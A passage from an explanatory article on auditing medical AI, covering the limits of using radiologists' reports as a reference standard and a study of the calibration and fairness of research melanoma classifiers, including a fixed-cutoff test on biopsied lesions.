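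Using existing reports also reduces the work of labeling. But as in the Royal College of Radiologists' sample audit, a disease that both the software and the radiologist missed counts as a correct clearance. Conversely, if the software correctly does not clear an X-ray that the radiologist wrongly called normal, it appears too cautious. Having an expert reread only the disagreements would correct the second error but not the first.

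### Skin-cancer classifiers built for research

Research models are easier to audit than products because anyone can run them and see every score. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) checked the winning model from a 2020 international competition to detect melanoma in skin photographs and compared it with the second- and third-placed models. The researchers tested the models on the competition's images and on images from a separate study, PROVE-AI, and measured discrimination and calibration by sex, age and skin tone.

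The models ranked lesions well but often overestimated the risk of cancer, and they were less well calibrated on new images. The competition had ranked entries by AUROC, so it did not reward accurate probabilities. The researchers also call for better records of patients' characteristics, since an auditor cannot check a group that the data do not identify.

The winning model had done much better in a test of a fixed cutoff. The PROVE-AI researchers applied it to 603 lesions that doctors planned to biopsy, using a cutoff chosen in advance to catch 95% of melanomas. It caught 92 of the 95 melanomas and would have cleared 37% of the other lesions. A clinic could have used that cutoff even though the model's scores overstated the probability of melanoma.

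These results come from models tested on collected images, and no patient's care depended on the scores. They don't establish whether the scores of any skin-cancer product now in clinics have the same fault, because those products use other models, which their makers may have recalibrated.
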